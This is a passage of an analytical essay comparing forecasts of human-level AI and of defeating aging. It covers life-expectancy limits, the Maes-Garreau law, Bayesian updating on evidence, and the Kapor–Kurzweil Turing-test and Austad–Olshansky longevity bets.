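De Grey's best-known forecast is hard to judge because it was conditional. In 2004 he thought it highly probable that researchers would triple the remaining lifespan of middle-aged mice within ten years if they received about $100 million a year. By 2014 they had neither received that funding nor achieved the result, so the forecast didn't strictly fail, but it can't be counted as a success.

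His dates for people have moved as well. In 2006 he gave a 50% chance of a first set of repair therapies within about 25 years (by 2031). In a 2016 interview reproduced in Fight Aging!'s *The Actuarial Press Interviews Aubrey de Grey*, he gave even odds of reaching escape velocity in 20 to 25 years (between 2036 and 2041). One reader complained that he had been promising control of aging in 25 years for at least a decade. The site's author replied that the date had always depended on funding, and the reader answered that tools developed with other people's money, such as CRISPR, should have brought it closer. The reader's answer is a good one, and it suggests that the remaining work was harder than de Grey had thought.

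In the same interview, de Grey acknowledged at least a 10% chance that escape velocity was more than 100 years away. When Kushner asked Kurzweil whether he could be wrong about the singularity, Kurzweil allowed only that it might take "a few years longer".

### Limits on life expectancy that people passed

Skeptics have often proposed limits to life expectancy that were soon exceeded. In *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (2002), the demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel showed that women's life expectancy in the country where it was highest had risen by about three months a year since 1840. On average, life expectancy passed experts' proposed limits within five years. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin calculated a limit of about 65 years, unaware that women's life expectancy in New Zealand had already exceeded it.

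In 1990 Jay Olshansky and his colleagues also proposed a limit. They thought life expectancy for men and women combined was unlikely to exceed 85 unless researchers found a way to slow aging. Hong Kong has since passed 85 without such a method. According to Haycock's report for BioWorld, Olshansky's team estimated in 2001 when three countries would reach 85 if death rates kept falling as they had from 1985 to 1995. The table compares those estimates with a rough projection that continues each country's average gain from 2001 to 2024.

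| Country | Olshansky's date for 85 | Life expectancy in 2024 | Date for 85 at the pace since 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2033 | About 83 | Late 2030s |
| Japan | 2035 | About 84 | Early 2030s |
| United States | 2182 | 79 | 2090s |

The estimates for France and Japan have held up well so far. The American one looks far too pessimistic because, as the demographer Ronald Lee told Haycock at the time, ten years was too short to extrapolate from. American life expectancy had risen by a year between 1995 and 1998, almost as much as in the decade Olshansky used.

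Optimists made larger errors. Olshansky recalled that some had expected death rates to fall by 2% a year at every age from 1985, but American rates fell by only about 0.4% a year over the next decade. The trend Oeppen and Vaupel described has also slowed. If the record life expectancy for women had kept rising by three months a year, it would have been between 90 and 91 by 2024, but in Hong Kong it was only about 88. All these errors amount to a few years of life, so even the worst is weak evidence about whether a new kind of treatment could add decades.

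### Forecasters who underestimated AI

In AI, cautious forecasters have recently made the larger mistakes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) whether an AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The specialists put the chance at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that score in July 2025. The institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

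AI researchers have also moved their forecasts earlier. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, they gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In 2023 the date was 2047, and in December 2024 it was 2042. The researchers may partly have been following fashion, since ChatGPT came out between the first two surveys, but they also had new evidence of what AI could do.

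Some enthusiasts have expected too much. *2025 in AI predictions* records a forecast that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, by the end of 2025. The best score it found was 37.2%. Musk's guess that AI would be smarter than any single person by about the end of 2025 was also too early by most definitions.

### Do people predict rescue just before they die?

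The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told Kushner that the singularity is a new religion, and that "fanatics always think that the end of time comes in their own lifetime". Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired magazine, had a similar suspicion. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, he proposed the Maes-Garreau law, that people tend to predict wonderful technologies will arrive at the last date when they could still benefit from them. Kelly named it partly after Pattie Maes of MIT, who had compared people's predicted dates for mind uploading with the years when they would turn 70. The dates matched for every person, according to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, but nobody kept the data.

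Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the rule on a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the middle of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance. For 55 of the predictions, he and Sotala could estimate how long the forecaster would live. They subtracted the expected year of death from the predicted year. If the rule held, most differences would be close to zero.

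Only 12 of the 55 forecasts (22%) put the arrival of AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death, before or after. If the dates had been spread evenly from 30 years before the expected death to 30 years after it, about 17% would have fallen that close. The sample clearly contradicts the idea that most people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them, but it is too small to rule out a mild tendency to do so.

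AI Impacts checked an edited version of the data another way, by correlating forecasters' ages with how long they expected to wait for AI. If everyone expected AI to arrive when they turned 80, a 30-year-old would predict it in 50 years and a 70-year-old in ten, and the correlation would be −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, which is practically zero.

Armstrong and Sotala did find a different pattern, with about a third of the predictions putting AI 16 to 25 years away. That is soon enough to be exciting but late enough that the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

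Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly concluded that experts predicted no differently from anyone else. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a column of their spreadsheet. The column recorded how people justified their predictions, not whether they were experts, and some people, including Kurzweil and Good, appeared in both groups. The test of the Maes-Garreau law didn't depend on that column. Armstrong then compared groups defined by occupation.

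| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but people's predictions vary more with their occupation than with their age. One likely reason is that people who expect AGI soon more often choose to work on it, which is also a bias, but one unrelated to fear of death.

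Neither test covered predictions about aging, where wishful thinking should be strongest. AI Impacts points out that human-level AI would not directly save anyone's life, whereas uploading might. Kurzweil's dates fit the law. He would have been 76 at the first tipping point he predicted and would be 84 in 2032, both near the end of a normal life. De Grey would be between 73 and 78 at the date to which he gave even odds in 2016. But wishful thinking isn't the only possible explanation for the law. Kelly suggests that people find it hard to picture the world after their own death, so they predict that whatever they can imagine will happen before they die.

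Vinge only partly fits the idea that forecasts follow the forecaster's wishes. He expected superhuman intelligence by 2023, when he would be 79, and he died in March 2024, so his predicted date fell just within his lifetime. But he thought the result might be human extinction, which he is unlikely to have wished for.

### Faith and money

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared the hopes of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with Jewish and Christian visions of the end of the world. In both, people suffer in a flawed world and weak bodies until a sudden change brings a perfect world and new bodies that never die. Becker likewise describes an ideology of "technological salvation", in which a powerful enough computer solves every human problem.

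Becker also gives a more personal explanation. Kurzweil's father died of a heart attack in 1970, when Kurzweil was 22. Kurzweil kept 50 boxes of his father's belongings and hopes that AI will use them to recreate him. He has already put his father's writings into a language model, which produced the answer "Love" to a question about the meaning of life. Kurzweil has never hidden this motive, telling Rolling Stone that he had "made an issue of overcoming death". He also posed with an end-of-the-world placard announcing the singularity.

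Others see a commercial motive. In 2009 Kushner reported that Kurzweil earned up to $30,000 per speech and sold his own nutritional supplements, which were supposed to help customers live until technology could save them. Singularity University, which he helped found, charged $15,000 for a nine-day course, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*. AI companies have much more at stake, because they need investors to fund increasingly expensive training, and investors will pay more if they expect AGI soon.

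But skeptics can have commercial motives too. LeCun's new company has raised money by arguing that the rest of the industry is on the wrong path. De Grey told an actuarial magazine that the people who pay actuaries "really don't want to know the truth" about longer lives, because pension plans and insurers would have to change their contracts. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who accuses some AI company heads of exaggerating the dangers of AI so that regulation will keep out competitors.

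Proponents rightly reply that a motive doesn't make a claim false. People wanted to fly long before they could, and the Wright brothers hoped to make money from it. A motive does affect how much we should learn from someone's opinion. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (chance they would say it if true) / (chance they would say it if false).

Suppose someone thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being true, then hears it from an expert who would make the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. The odds triple, and the probability rises to 25%. If a strong motive would lead the expert to make the claim 90% of the time either way, the probability stays at 10%. Such a motive can make the expert's word worthless as evidence, but it can't by itself make the claim less likely.

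This applies only to opinions, because anyone can check an argument or a measurement without trusting its author. A motive is still a good reason to check the choices the author made. Kurzweil's chart of accelerating progress depends on which milestones he included, and Becker notes that Kurzweil left out several, including gunpowder, the railroad and the germ theory of disease. Becker attributes this to bias rather than dishonesty. People remember recent events in more detail than distant ones, so almost any list of milestones will seem to speed up toward the present. Such checking matters less for METR's time horizons, because METR publishes its method and others have reanalyzed the results.

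### What forecasters expect now

The main forecasts of human-level AI differ by about 70 years. The table gives the median date for each, or the date Kurzweil gives.

| Forecast | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system that passes a Turing test, a language test and a school mathematics test, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Kurzweil | Software that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks | 2029 |
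| Metaculus, "general AI" | One system that passes a harder Turing test, does well on exams and programming problems, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, tasks | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2047, if before 2100 |
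| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | Machines that do every job better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |

The dates from Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, are as of July 2026. AI Futures, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts individual steps toward superhuman AI. Its scenario had AI take over a leading company's programming in 2027, but by late 2025 its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his own estimate to around 2030. In April 2026 the group estimated that METR's horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months, which favors an earlier date.

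The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Their median date of 2050 assumes that it will, so their overall estimate of the chance of AGI by 2050 was half of 80%, or 40%, rather than 50%.

Different definitions explain part of the spread. A machine could pass all four of Metaculus's easier tests and still be useless in most jobs. But definitions can't explain the 56-year gap between the answers to AI Impacts' two nearly identical questions. People who answer such surveys evidently don't have a settled date in mind.

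The disagreement also can't come mainly from different readings of recent data. Changing the doubling time of METR's horizons from four months to seven only moves the forecast for year-long tasks from 2028 to 2030. Forecasters whose dates differ by decades must disagree about whether the trend will last, or whether long computing tasks are a good measure of general ability. Fisher and Severini argue that such disagreements are mostly about how technology develops over the long run, and that technical knowledge of today's systems can't settle them. Evidence since they wrote in January 2025 has strengthened the case for rapid progress, but not enough to show how long it will last.

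Armstrong and Sotala usefully distinguish grind from insight. Grind is work that more money and effort reliably move forward, such as making smaller transistors, and people predict it fairly well. Nobody can predict when an insight will come. A date within a few years is reasonable if human-level AI needs only more computation and steady improvements, but the date could be almost anything if it needs an idea that no one has had. Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann Hypothesis. If the proof of it that Mowshowitz reported in November 2026 holds up, more computation can sometimes produce insights too, which would make the early dates more believable.

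Forecasts of human lifespan differ for a similar reason. In 2021 the statisticians Michael Pearce and Adrian Raftery estimated from data on the very old that someone will almost certainly break the record of 122 years by 2100, but that the chance of anyone reaching 130 is about 13%. Kurzweil told his Texas audience that some of them would "absolutely" live to 500. Pearce and Raftery extrapolated from people who had no treatment for aging, while Kurzweil assumes that such a treatment is coming and will keep improving.

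## What observations would tell the positions apart

Bayes' rule applies to events as well as to experts' opinions. An event is evidence for a claim only if it was more likely to happen if the claim is true than if it is false. The ratio of the two probabilities determines how far a reader should change their mind.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that human-level AI will arrive by 2035. The reader also thinks AI has a 60% chance of reliably completing month-long projects by the end of 2028 if that claim is true, and a 10% chance if it is false. If AI does so, the odds of the claim rise sixfold, from 1:4 to 6:4, which is a probability of 60%. If it doesn't, an outcome with a 40% chance if the claim is true and a 90% chance if it is false, the probability falls to 10%. Success would change the reader's estimate much more than failure, but the reader should give success only a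 20% chance overall.

Another benchmark record would barely change a reader's estimate, because AI companies release stronger models every few months and skeptics expect new records too. If the chance of a record within a year is 99% when the claim is true and 95% when it is false, a record would raise an estimate of 20% to less than 21%. A year without a record would change the estimate far more, lowering it from 20% to below 5%, because the chance of such a year is 1% if the claim is true and 5% if it is false.

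Another drug that makes mice live 10% longer would also do little to tell the positions apart. The Interventions Testing Program has already found 14 drugs or combinations that lengthen the lives of mice, so one more is about as likely whether or not people now alive will escape aging. If several drugs act on the same growth signals, their results mostly repeat a single finding, so ten such results are not ten times as much evidence as one.

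### What to watch for

The observations below are demanding because easier ones would fit both positions. The dates come from proponents' forecasts or from rough calculations based on them.

| Observation | Proponents should expect it by | Skeptics expect | Who publishes the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes at least 80% of month-long projects for ordinary employers without help | End of 2028 | Success mainly on well-specified computing tasks | METR comes closest |
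| AI research goes twice as fast because of AI, for at least two years | End of 2028 | A short burst that fades | METR and the AI companies; Epoch AI for the pace of progress |
| The FDA approves 200 new drugs a year, and most take less than five years to develop | 2035 | 50 to 100 a year, each taking about ten years | The FDA for approvals; academic researchers for development times |
| Mice treated from two-thirds of their normal lifespan live three times their remaining time | 2030 | An increase of less than half | The Interventions Testing Program and the LEV Foundation |
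| A treatment halves deaths from all causes among healthy older people | Early 2030s | A reduction of a fifth at most | The researchers who run the trial |
| Regulators accept a biomarker of aging in place of deaths | 2035 | Not before 2040 | The FDA |
| Death rates at ages 70 to 90 fall by about 8% a year for five years | 2037 | 1% to 2% a year | National statistical offices |

The first date comes from METR's time horizons. Starting from an 80% horizon of about four hours in March 2026, AI needs between five and six doublings to reach a working month, or about 167 hours. At four months per doubling, that would take until January 2028. The date in the table is almost a year later because work outside tests is messier. Success would support the claim about human-level AI, but it wouldn't show that language models were the right route to it. If the successful system used LeCun's architecture,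 he would have been right about the method and the industry roughly right about the date.

The baseline for research speed is Epoch's index, which has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. Double that pace would be 28 points a year. METR found that Anthropic's models have lately improved 1.9 times as fast as before, which is nearly double, but the finding covers one company and about a year. Two more years at that pace across the industry would be hard to explain by chance. Bigger computing budgets could still be the cause, so someone would also have to compare similar research teams with and without AI, which only the companies can easily do.

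Amodei's tenfold speed-up implies about 500 approved drugs a year. A hundred a year would not refute the skeptics, because better success rates in trials could by themselves nearly double approvals. Development times matter as much as the number of approvals, since running more projects at once would raise approvals without getting any one drug approved sooner.

Amodei's medical forecast also starts only once powerful AI exists. If powerful AI arrives late, ordinary drug approval figures in 2035 won't show whether a lack of intelligence is holding medicine back. But suppose AI reliably does month-long projects by 2028 and later meets Amodei's full definition, and the FDA is still approving about 50 drugs a year in 2038. That would be strong evidence against the claim that human-level AI quickly ends aging, even though the claim about AI itself had come true.

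Experiments on mice could provide the earliest evidence on whether repairing damage works. A test of de Grey's milestone takes about three years, so a study that began in January 2027 could succeed by early 2030. His 2006 forecasts left about 15 years between that result and the first set of therapies for people. He later estimated even odds of escape velocity between 2036 and 2041. On the same schedule, that required the mouse result between about 2021 and 2026, so it is already late. AI might shorten the time between success in mice and therapies for people, but a proponent who relies on this should estimate by how much.

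A drug that cut deaths in people by a fifth would be a fine result for medicine, but it would still fit Olshansky's view because it would add only a few years of life. Halving deaths among healthy people would be new, and it would give researchers their first good chance to validate a biomarker, which is why the table puts the biomarker after the trial. Skeptics can point out that researchers needed 12 years to validate bone density, a much simpler measurement.

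Falling death rates are the most direct evidence, because escape velocity requires them to fall by about 8% a year. Single years are misleading, since a severe flu season raises death rates and the return to normal then looks like rapid progress. The difference is clear over five years, when death rates would fall by 35% at 8.3% a year but by only 7% at 1.5% a year. Skeptics consider the larger fall so unlikely that it would persuade most of them. If the probability of that fall were 30% with the claim true and 1% with it false, even a reader who had given the claim a 5% chance would raise that to 61% after seeing the fall.

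Kurzweil's forecast can be checked earlier, in 2028. He said that in 2024 people got back four months of life each year, and he expects this to reach 12 months by about 2032. If the gain grows at a steady rate, death rates must be falling by nearly 5% a year in 2028. If they fall by only 1% or 2% that year, progress will already be well behind his forecast.

### What a missed date shows

A missed date weakens only the forecasts made for that date. A reader who gives a 20% chance of escape velocity within 50 years, spread evenly over the five decades, would lower that figure only to about 17% if the first decade passed without it. Kurzweil's forecast would have failed by then, but de Grey's forecast of even odds for 2036 to 2041 and Austad's bet on 2150 would still be open.

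A forecaster who postpones the predicted date by a year every year can never be proved wrong. Readers can guard against this by recording the first date and counting each postponement as a partial failure. Rodney Brooks checks his own forecasts this way every New Year's Day. Postponement can be reasonable, as when research money never arrives, but it should still lower the forecaster's credibility somewhat unless the forecast stated that condition beforehand, as de Grey's did.

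### Nobody can turn 150 before 2059

Some predictions, such as that someone will live to 150, will stay untested for decades however fast medicine advances. The oldest living person with a verified age is Ethel Caterham of Surrey, England, who was born on August 21, 1909, according to CP24's *World’s oldest person Ethel Caterham celebrates 117th birthday* (2026). She was still the oldest in late November 2026, according to UNIAN's *A 116-year-old Italian woman celebrated her birthday*. She would turn 150 on August 21, 2059, and nobody else with a verified age could do so earlier.

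Even that date is only a theoretical minimum. If half of the people her age die each year, her chance of living until then is less than one in a billion. A treatment that got someone to 150 would more likely have started at a younger age. Someone who is 90 in 2026 would turn 150 in 2086, and someone who is 60 would turn 150 in 2116.

The record for the longest life cannot be broken soon either. Jeanne Calment lived 122 years and 164 days (Saunders, 2026, *This is the oldest person in the world alive today*), and Caterham, the oldest living person, would not pass her until February 2032. A new record would also be weak evidence, since the statisticians Pearce and Raftery think one is almost certain by 2100 even without any treatment for aging. Death rates at 80 would be better evidence because they depend on millions of people rather than one exceptional person, and they would start to fall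 decades before anyone turned 150.

### Kapor against Kurzweil

Proponents and skeptics have had to agree on exact terms for two public bets. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins (Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), in *Bet 1*).

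Alan Turing left most details of his test open, so the two men had to supply them. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the procedure:

1. A committee with one member for each side and one in the middle chooses three judges and three "foils", people who compete with the computer and whom the judges do not know.
2. Each judge chats by text for two hours with each of the four candidates, which makes 24 hours of interviews. Candidates may invent their life stories.
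3. Each judge labels every candidate human or machine, then ranks the four from least to most human.
4. The computer passes if at least two judges label it human and its median rank equals or beats that of at least two foils.

A machine could imitate people perfectly and still fail the test. If every judge guessed at random which candidate was the machine and ranked the rest at random, the machine would pass a trial 9 times in 16, or 56% of the time. Each session has at least three trials, but the published rules do not specify how many the machine must pass. In a session of three, a perfect imitator would have a 92% chance of success if it had to pass one trial and a 59% chance if it had to pass two. The committee should specify the number before 2029.

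Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego have since run shorter tests, in which judges chatted with a person and an AI model at the same time for five minutes and then chose which was human. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time. The researchers had instructed both models to play a shy young person who uses internet slang. Without that persona, their scores fell to 36% and 38%, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

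Five minutes is much shorter than two hours, so the researchers repeated the test with 15 minutes and 205 new participants. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that judges chose GPT-5 59% of the time. The earlier 73% was for a different model, so the drop may have nothing to do with the extra time. Judges chose LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time in both tests, so the extra ten minutes did not help them against that model. This somewhat favors Kurzweil, though his opponents would still have eight times as long and could give each candidate their full attention.

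The choice of judges may matter more than the time. Students from the same university did slightly better than strangers recruited online, perhaps because they could ask about campus life. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of individual people, notes that judges who know language models well are better at detecting them. The bet's committee can choose such judges, and Kapor's side has good reason to ask for them.

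The medium also makes a large difference. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that hold spoken conversations. No system passed as human more than 38% of the time, while real speakers did so 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. These results don't count against Kurzweil, because his rules allow only text.

Gary Marcus thinks the Turing test hardly matters. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, he argues that it measures human gullibility, and that a program that fools people for a few minutes may not fool a trained judge for hours. He recalls Eugene Goostman, a 2014 chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and changed the subject when it could not answer. Kurzweil also rejected the claim that Goostman had passed, and expected a long period of doubtful claims before a real pass, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

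Marcus also points out that ChatGPT without a persona lost to ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s. This is true of GPT-4o, but it scored 21% to ELIZA's 23%, and GPT-4.5 without a persona did clearly better than ELIZA. His point about what the judges noticed is stronger. They mostly made small talk and tended to take typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human. Bergen agrees that the test increasingly measures how humanlike a machine seems rather than how intelligent it is. A very capable model has to hide much of what it knows to pass.

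Marcus would rather see a comprehension challenge, in which a machine watches a new television program and answers questions about it, such as which characters are lying and why. He has offered to bet that no current system would come close to human performance, but nobody has built the full test, which he thinks could cost $25 million to $50 million. His offer is useful because it ties a skeptic's position to an ability that can be tested. He made it in 2025, so it doesn't cover the models of late 2026.

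The bet remains open. In May 2026 Kurzweil still expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029, according to La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos*. In September 2025, 524 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) put his chance of winning at 85%.

If most people expect Kurzweil to win his bet with Kapor, a win would change their minds less than a loss. Suppose he has a 95% chance of winning if human-level AI arrives by 2035 and an 80% chance if it does not, since good mimicry may need much less than human-level ability. A reader who starts with a 20% estimate that human-level AI will arrive by 2035 would then raise it to only 23% if Kurzweil wins, but lower it to 6% if he loses.

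### Austad against Olshansky

The second bet began when Steven Austad said that the first person to reach 150 was probably already alive. Jay Olshansky disagreed, and on September 15, 2000, each put $150 into an investment fund. Austad wins if someone born before 2001 reaches 150 "with cognition intact" (McCann, *Wanna Bet?*). According to Fight Aging!'s *The Long Term Wager on Living to 150* (2016), the president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science will pick three scientists to name the winner on January 1, 2150, and the winner's descendants will receive the money.

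The bet's two dates are slightly inconsistent. Someone born in June 2000 counts as born before 2001 but would be only 149 on the day the bet is decided. Unless the three scientists agree to wait, only people born by January 1, 2000, can win it for Austad.

The bet also does not exactly match the scientific disagreement behind it. Newswise's original announcement, *Scientists Bet $500 Million on Whose Aging Theory Will Prove Best*, reported Olshansky's position that humans cannot live past 130. If someone lives to 140, Olshansky's heirs will collect the money even though he was wrong about the limit.

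In 2016, after a study in *Nature* argued that human lifespan had already reached its limit, each man added another $150. The first $300 had by then grown to $1,275, or about 9.5% a year. At that rate the enlarged fund would be worth about $280 million by 2150. At 7% a year it would be worth only about $13 million. (Proponents and skeptics of the singularity should both find this familiar, since a small change in an exponential rate makes an enormous difference over a century.)

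Both men held to their positions in *The Billion Dollar Bet*, a May 2025 podcast from The World as You'll Know It. Austad told Herald Scotland that he was "more convinced than ever" because he expects drugs that slow aging.

Austad could win without anyone having reached escape velocity. He needs only one person among the billions alive in 2000, and that person could be an extreme exception who gained 30 years from a drug that gave most people ten. A win for Olshansky would show much more, because it would mean that nobody who is 27 or older in 2026 had reached 150 with a clear mind. People born later could still escape aging, but nearly everyone who has taken part in this debate would have been too old.

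Neither bettor expects to live to see the result, but their heirs may learn it before 2150. Anyone who is 150 on January 1, 2150 must have turned 130 by January 1, 2130, so if no one born before 2001 has reached 130 by then, Olshansky's side will have won twenty years early.
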